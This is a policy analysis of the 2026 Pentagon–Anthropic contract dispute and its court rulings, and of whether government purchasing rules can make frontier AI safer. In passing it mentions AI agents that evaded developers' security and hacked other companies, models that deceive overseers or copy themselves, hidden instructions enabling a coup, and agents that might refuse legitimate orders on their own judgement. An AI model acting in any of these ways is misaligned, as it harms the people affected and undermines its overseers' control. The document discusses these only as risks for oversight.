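Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes a more moderate argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they can rely on.

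The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. Parnell also said it didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the bans would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, though it could still object to a company setting them.

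### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. His first objection was that Anthropic's testing suggested Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect people less than it seems to.

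Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This strongly counters the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since a customer that can leave doesn't have to accept a supplier's limits. Lin's order records no dispute that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and the lawsuits are about the penalties the Pentagon added.

A supplier's refusal is still a weak way to limit surveillance. It covers only that company's product, and the Pentagon can look for the same capability from another company. Anthropic also couldn't have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. Only a law could bind the government regardless of which model it used.

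### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the labels. Tillman (2026), in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, quotes Lin's view that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

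| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason for the label | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
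| Risk from new versions of Claude | The Pentagon tests each one before using it | Anthropic shapes each one through training |
| Result | Label, boycott and government-wide ban blocked | Claude stays excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain |

The Pentagon at first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. It dropped this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that the company can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a later version. Lin found no evidence that it would, and noted that the only risk analysis was a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced his decision.

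Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order the boycott. Lin also found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Claude. But Anthropic lost a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the ruling doesn't require any agency to keep buying Claude.

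The D.C. Circuit majority thought the 2018 law didn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority was less reassured by Anthropic's lack of access to installed models, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic decides how to train them.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

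The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. They are harder to reconcile on motive, since both courts judged the same events. Lin had the more direct evidence, because the Pentagon's memo listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among its reasons.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since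 2018. The government may also challenge Lin's ruling, as Axios expected in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic has lost much of its military business. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The status of the original agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended. Even if Anthropic lost the agreement's full $200 million, the loss would be $100 million a year, about 0.1% of its annualised revenue in October.

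The damage to Anthropic's other business could have been much greater. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the blacklisting. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

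By September, Anthropic said the label had already cost it billions, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are the company's own estimates, and it had reason to present its losses as large while it was suing. It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check the estimates.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing, and the government used this to argue that the label had done little harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because the court had been protecting the company since late March. The boycott and government-wide ban were in force for just under four weeks. Anthropic's growth therefore shows that it could survive a short boycott followed by a long exclusion from the Pentagon, but not that it could have survived everything Hegseth announced. The effect on its individual users is unknown.

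Civilian agencies returned to using Claude fairly quickly. GSA removed Claude from its testing platform on February 27 and publicly backed the president, but by late November it was again offering Claude to agencies at a discount.

The government also wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and news reports cited by Lin suggested that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer with a model that officials badly want has some protection against a boycott, because the boycott would also deprive the government of that model.

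### The terms rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he wasn't neutral. Lin's order doesn't reproduce OpenAI's contract, so it doesn't show whether the safety layer prevents any use that the law allows.

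Google's Gemini is also going onto the Pentagon's classified networks, according to MeriTalk. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so the "any lawful use" term should apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI when they sell to the Pentagon. The order doesn't show whether any of them negotiated exceptions or later revised the terms.

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

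### Evidence of a deterrent effect

Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships because of the blacklisting, and that their members feared similar treatment. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the blacklisting would discourage experts from openly discussing AI's risks. These are first-hand accounts, but they come from groups that wanted Anthropic to win.

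Whether the episode made other developers more compliant can only be inferred. Tillipman argues that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of defying the government, and that this partly explains why OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the June order on testing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, thinks the September ruling will leave contractors less certain about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

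Neither argument includes an example of a developer that dropped a safeguard out of fear. If Hegseth's account is right, Anthropic's rivals hadn't objected to the Pentagon's terms even before he punished Anthropic, so they may simply have wanted the contracts or seen nothing wrong with the terms.

The clearest sign of a deterrent effect would be a developer that had planned to insist on a restriction but gave it up after February. Developers usually make such decisions in private negotiations, so the public might never find out.

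### How far one case can be generalised

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before anyone threatened it. The threats and penalties won no further concessions. In the earlier model of a developer's choices, Anthropic acted as if no contract was worth dropping the last two restrictions. It told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

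The case shows that a developer can refuse the US government and survive, but it doesn't show that most would. Few suppliers have what Anthropic had: a public mission, fast-growing private sales and enough money for two lawsuits against the government. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in quickly, without anyone hearing about it.

The legal limits are only partly settled. A government can stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. Under Lin's ruling, it can't punish the company for criticising the government, and the defence secretary can't order other firms to stop dealing with the company. But if the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a developer's refusal to accept a contract term as a security risk and exclude the developer from its contractors' military work too. A developer that refused a term would then risk losing sales across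 the defence industry as well as its own contract.

The government used its power to try to remove a developer's restrictions. This would have changed Anthropic's promises about military use of Claude Gov without changing the Claude that everyone else uses. A future defence secretary could try to use the same law against a developer that refused a safety condition, such as outside testing. That would be harder to justify, because the law concerns the risk that someone will manipulate or disable a product, and refusing a test doesn't obviously create that risk.

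## Could purchasing rules make frontier models safer?

Purchasing rules could make the models that governments use safer and fund independent tests that would also benefit other customers. They are a poor way to control how a developer trains its models or uses them internally. The US government hasn't adopted the most ambitious proposal, which would make federal contracts depend on a safety review before a model's release.

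### Safety reviews as a condition of contracts

In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a purchasing rule to President Trump in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*. To win federal contracts, a frontier developer would have to complete a government evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release". CAISI, the federal AI testing office, would help develop the tests, which would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The tests could later cover other dangers, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves.

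The reviews would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing to train frontier models, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group prefers to set thresholds for companies rather than models because a model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing power around it. Officials would have to step aside from a review if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer, as the Pentagon is with Anthropic.

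Because approval would come before release, this condition could protect every customer. But Trump's June order made early government access voluntary and didn't tie contracts to it.

The June order relies on classified tests. Tillipman would instead have CAISI publish a common testing method, accredited outside organisations run the tests, and the National Security Agency supply secret details about threats in a confidential annex. This would keep the exact questions secret while making the standard public. Using several testers would also avoid giving one office access to every unreleased model.

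Tillipman's plan needs money and legal backing from Congress. It also needs qualified testers, and Royall pointed out in 2025 that AI had nothing like the independent laboratories that test other products governments buy.

### Limits on what agencies do with a model

A safe model can still do harm if an agency uses it for the wrong job. *Government Procurement of AI* (Hampton, 2024) is the non-profit Future of Life Institute's response to a Biden administration memorandum. To address this problem, it proposes that each agency define a model's "operational design domain", including who will use it, for what, and whom it could affect. The agency would favour bidders that had reduced the risks within that domain, ban other uses and carry out regular audits.

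A benefits office that bought a model to summarise claims couldn't start using it to reject claims without a new assessment. Agencies could get waivers only with detailed evidence and for a limited time, and the rules would cover national security systems, which the memorandum exempted. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in 2025, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy takes nearly the opposite approach. Limiting models to narrow domains also suits single-purpose tools better than general assistants.

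*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that work for the government. Officials who want to break the law usually need other people's help, and some of those people refuse. AI agents that obey every order would remove this protection. An agency could require such refusals in a contract and test for them with simulated orders.

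This condition is compatible with an "any lawful use" term because it doesn't restrict lawful uses. But deciding what is lawful is difficult. An agent that relies on its own judgement might refuse a legitimate order in an emergency, while one that trusts the official giving the order offers little protection. The condition also wouldn't resolve Anthropic's complaint that existing law permits too much surveillance.

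*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. One safeguard is for governments to use several suppliers for sensitive functions such as defence, so that a hidden instruction in one company's model wouldn't affect every system. But using several suppliers doesn't make it more likely that one will refuse an order if they have all promised to obey it.

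### California's rules for suppliers

California has changed its approach several times since 2024. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) required bidders to give details of any generative AI they would use or offer. The state dropped this form the next year, according to the department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Bidders must now notify the state if they will supply generative AI or use it in a way that materially affects the work. The agency's chief information officer then assesses the risk, and the state can add special terms or reject the bid.

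Buying an ordinary office assistant is easier. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* lets agencies order from contracts the state has already negotiated. State agencies under the governor assess the risk themselves and send the assessment to the department only if they rate the risk moderate or high. This saves time, but an agency that underestimates a risk may not get a second opinion.

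In March 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil liberties. The order doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI, though officials could add them. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order also doesn't have the force of law or direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order on AI safety refers to the March one but doesn't report any new certification.

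### European and British practice

Public bodies in the European Union can choose to add a set of model contract clauses for AI to their contracts. The version published in March 2025 follows the EU's AI Act, with a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The clauses cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and leave payment and liability to the main contract. They suit a system with a defined purpose, such as sorting job applications, better than a frontier model with thousands of possible uses.

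The European Commission planned to revise the EU's purchasing rules in 2026, partly to give European suppliers an advantage in strategic industries. Like South Korea's quotas, such a preference would favour models based on where they come from rather than how safe they are.

Britain has mostly kept safety testing separate from purchasing. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models with developers' cooperation. Developers may be more open with testers who don't decide whether they win a contract, but they also lose less if they stop cooperating.

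### Checking a supplier's claims

Many purchasing rules rely on suppliers to describe their own products, and the best study of these descriptions has discouraging results. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 fact sheets that suppliers completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies that publishes template contract clauses for AI. It also draws on interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

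The form asks 23 open questions. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. Sixteen suppliers got full marks for explaining their product's purpose, but 22 got the lowest score for describing its training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without giving a figure. One supplier that did give a result claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which the public can't check because it hasn't seen the test.

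Suppliers had reasons to be vague. The coalition keeps the forms in a searchable registry, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements and worried that competitors would read them. Many suppliers had also built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

The suppliers interviewed each had at most 200 employees, so the results may not apply to frontier developers. OpenAI knows far more about its models than a company that rents them, but it also has valuable secrets to protect. The forms were also voluntary, and a legal duty might produce better answers.

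Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation and combining them with audits, trials or independent tests. California's proposed certifications would have the same weakness as the fact sheets if officials accepted a company's explanation without checking it.

### Training and internal use

A developer can cause harm with a model it hasn't sold to anyone. Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites AI agents that got around their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that reviewing models before release isn't enough, because unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. It also wants developers to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models.

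A government could try to write broader duties into its contracts, such as giving inspectors access during training. Purchase conditions can reach beyond the work the government pays for. For example, a former US order on contractors' hiring covered a company's whole workforce.

The law limits the conditions that governments can attach to purchases, however. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires conditions to be linked to what the public body is buying, which rules out demands about a company's general policies. A French city could probably ask how a developer had tested the model the city was buying, but not how the developer's engineers used a different, unreleased one. In the United States, several courts blocked President Biden's requirement that federal contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that it probably exceeded his purchasing powers. A developer could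 make a similar argument against a condition on its internal research.

### A change of government

Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and asks Congress to put the group's scheme into law. A purchasing condition may not even last until the next election, since California dropped its fact sheet while the same governor was in office.

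Tillipman is more optimistic, because federal schemes for managing risk have tended to outlast the administrations that created them. Once companies have paid to comply with a scheme and agencies rely on its results, a new administration has less reason to replace it. A safety test that developers resent and few officials use would be easier to drop.

Putting the condition in a long contract helps only a little, because it binds the developer but a later government can choose not to enforce it. The condition is more likely to survive if several states or countries adopt it separately, since one new government can't cancel it everywhere.

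### Developers that choose not to bid

A strict purchasing condition could leave a government with worse suppliers if the most careful developer refused it, but this depends on the condition. A requirement to test models should favour careful developers, because it should cost less for those that already test thoroughly. A demand for unrestricted use has the opposite effect, since it drives away companies that want to keep their safeguards.

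A government can reduce the risk by accepting tests a developer has done for another public body, and by letting suppliers keep restrictions stricter than its own. It could also start by scoring tested models higher in the competition, then require testing once enough developers can pass.

California's March order offers some protection to developers that lose federal work. The state's chief information security officer must review any new federal decision to label a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, the state will issue guidance to help its agencies keep buying from that company. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* calls this the order's most consequential part. This provision could preserve a developer's sales to California, but it couldn't replace the defence business that Anthropic lost.

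### One clause from wording to enforcement

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) describe how to turn a general principle into a specific requirement and then into a contract clause. They recommend checking the requirement before the system goes into use, and suggest approval procedures for model updates. They have not yet tried out this method.

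A contract could apply the principle that agencies should use only tested models through a clause such as: "The supplier must not provide a major update under this contract until an approved tester has completed the published tests and the agency has accepted the results." Most of the drafting effort would go into the terms surrounding that clause.

| Part of the clause | Possible term | Problem it prevents |
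|---|---|---|
| Major update | Any newly trained model, or any change that weakens safeguards | A developer calls a new model a minor fix |
| Tester | The agency chooses from an accredited list, and the developer pays a fixed fee | A developer picks a lenient tester |
| Tests | The method and pass mark are public, but the questions are secret | A developer trains for the questions, or officials move the pass mark |
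| Acceptance | The old model stays available until the agency approves the new one | Staff receive an untested model automatically |
| Flow-down | The main contractor gets the same promise from the developer | A reseller has no control over updates |
| Breach | The agency withholds part of the payment, then suspends the service | Ending the contract is too disruptive to be a believable threat |

Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1. The tester takes three weeks and the agency takes another week to decide, so staff get the model on March 29. With four major updates a year, staff would spend 16 weeks, or almost a third of the year, using an older model than private customers have.

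Suppose a model passes only if it gives useful help with a cyberattack in no more than 2 of 100 attempts, and the one being tested helps in 6. The developer adds a filter, the tester repeats the test, and the model passes. The developer could use the filter for all its customers, but the clause doesn't require it to.

If the clause applied to releases "to any customer" instead of "under this contract", no customer would get an update until it had been tested. That version would be much harder to enforce. An agency can protect itself from an untested update by staying on the old model, but it can stop a general release only by making it expensive for the developer.

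By the earlier estimate, moderate use by two million officials would bring OpenAI $40 million a month. If agencies withheld 10% of a month's payment, OpenAI would lose $4 million. It earns about $3.8 billion in four weeks, so if waiting to release a model cost it 1% of that, or $38 million, it would save money by releasing the model and paying the penalty. A condition meant to protect everyone therefore needs a much larger penalty, many more buyers or a law.

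### Purchase conditions and legislation

California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

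| | Purchase condition | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that sell to the government, and usually only the product sold | Large developers, whether or not they sell to the government |
| Speed | Can begin with the next contract | Needs a legislature's approval and a governor's signature |
| Durability | Officials can drop or ignore it | Lasts until the state repeals it or federal law overrides it |
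| Accountability | Contracts may be secret, and mainly bidders can challenge the terms | Legislators debate the rules, and developers must publish their frameworks |

Legislation's greatest advantage over purchasing rules is its wider coverage. SB 53 even requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An ordinary purchase of an AI office assistant would not give the state this information.

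The laws also rely heavily on developers' own reports. Newsom's September order asked officials to consider whether independent organisations should verify these reports and work on site in developers' laboratories. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which go further. The state would set basic standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. A purchase condition could hardly impose any of these measures on a whole company.

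These recommendations are not law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Purchasing is usually faster than legislation, as Bloomberg Government argues. Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 a year later. In September 2026 he signed two more laws, SB 813 on organisations that verify AI and AB 1405 on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 gives the state until 2029 to set up a register of auditors. Newsom's order later that month brought this work forward to December 2027, which is still more than a year after he signed the law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the software industry group BSA warned of conflicting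 standards. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer could lose more money from a canceled government contract than from breaking a law. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount OpenAI earns in under 11 minutes. Losing a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year would cost far more, if officials were willing to end it.

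The federal government could also override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal for Congress to adopt the main state rules as federal law and then override state laws. This could extend the protections to the whole country, but states could no longer strengthen them. Purchase conditions may be safer from federal override. According to the website State of AI, the White House's March 2026 policy framework would leave states in control of their own AI purchases.

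States could also use purchasing to help their new laws work. California must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by May 2027. Its agencies could then ask bidders for a report from one of these organisations, without waiting for a law that requires every developer to get one. This would give the organisations their first reliable customers, much as green public buildings gave architects a reason to train in green design. Other buyers could use the reports too if the state required developers to publish them.
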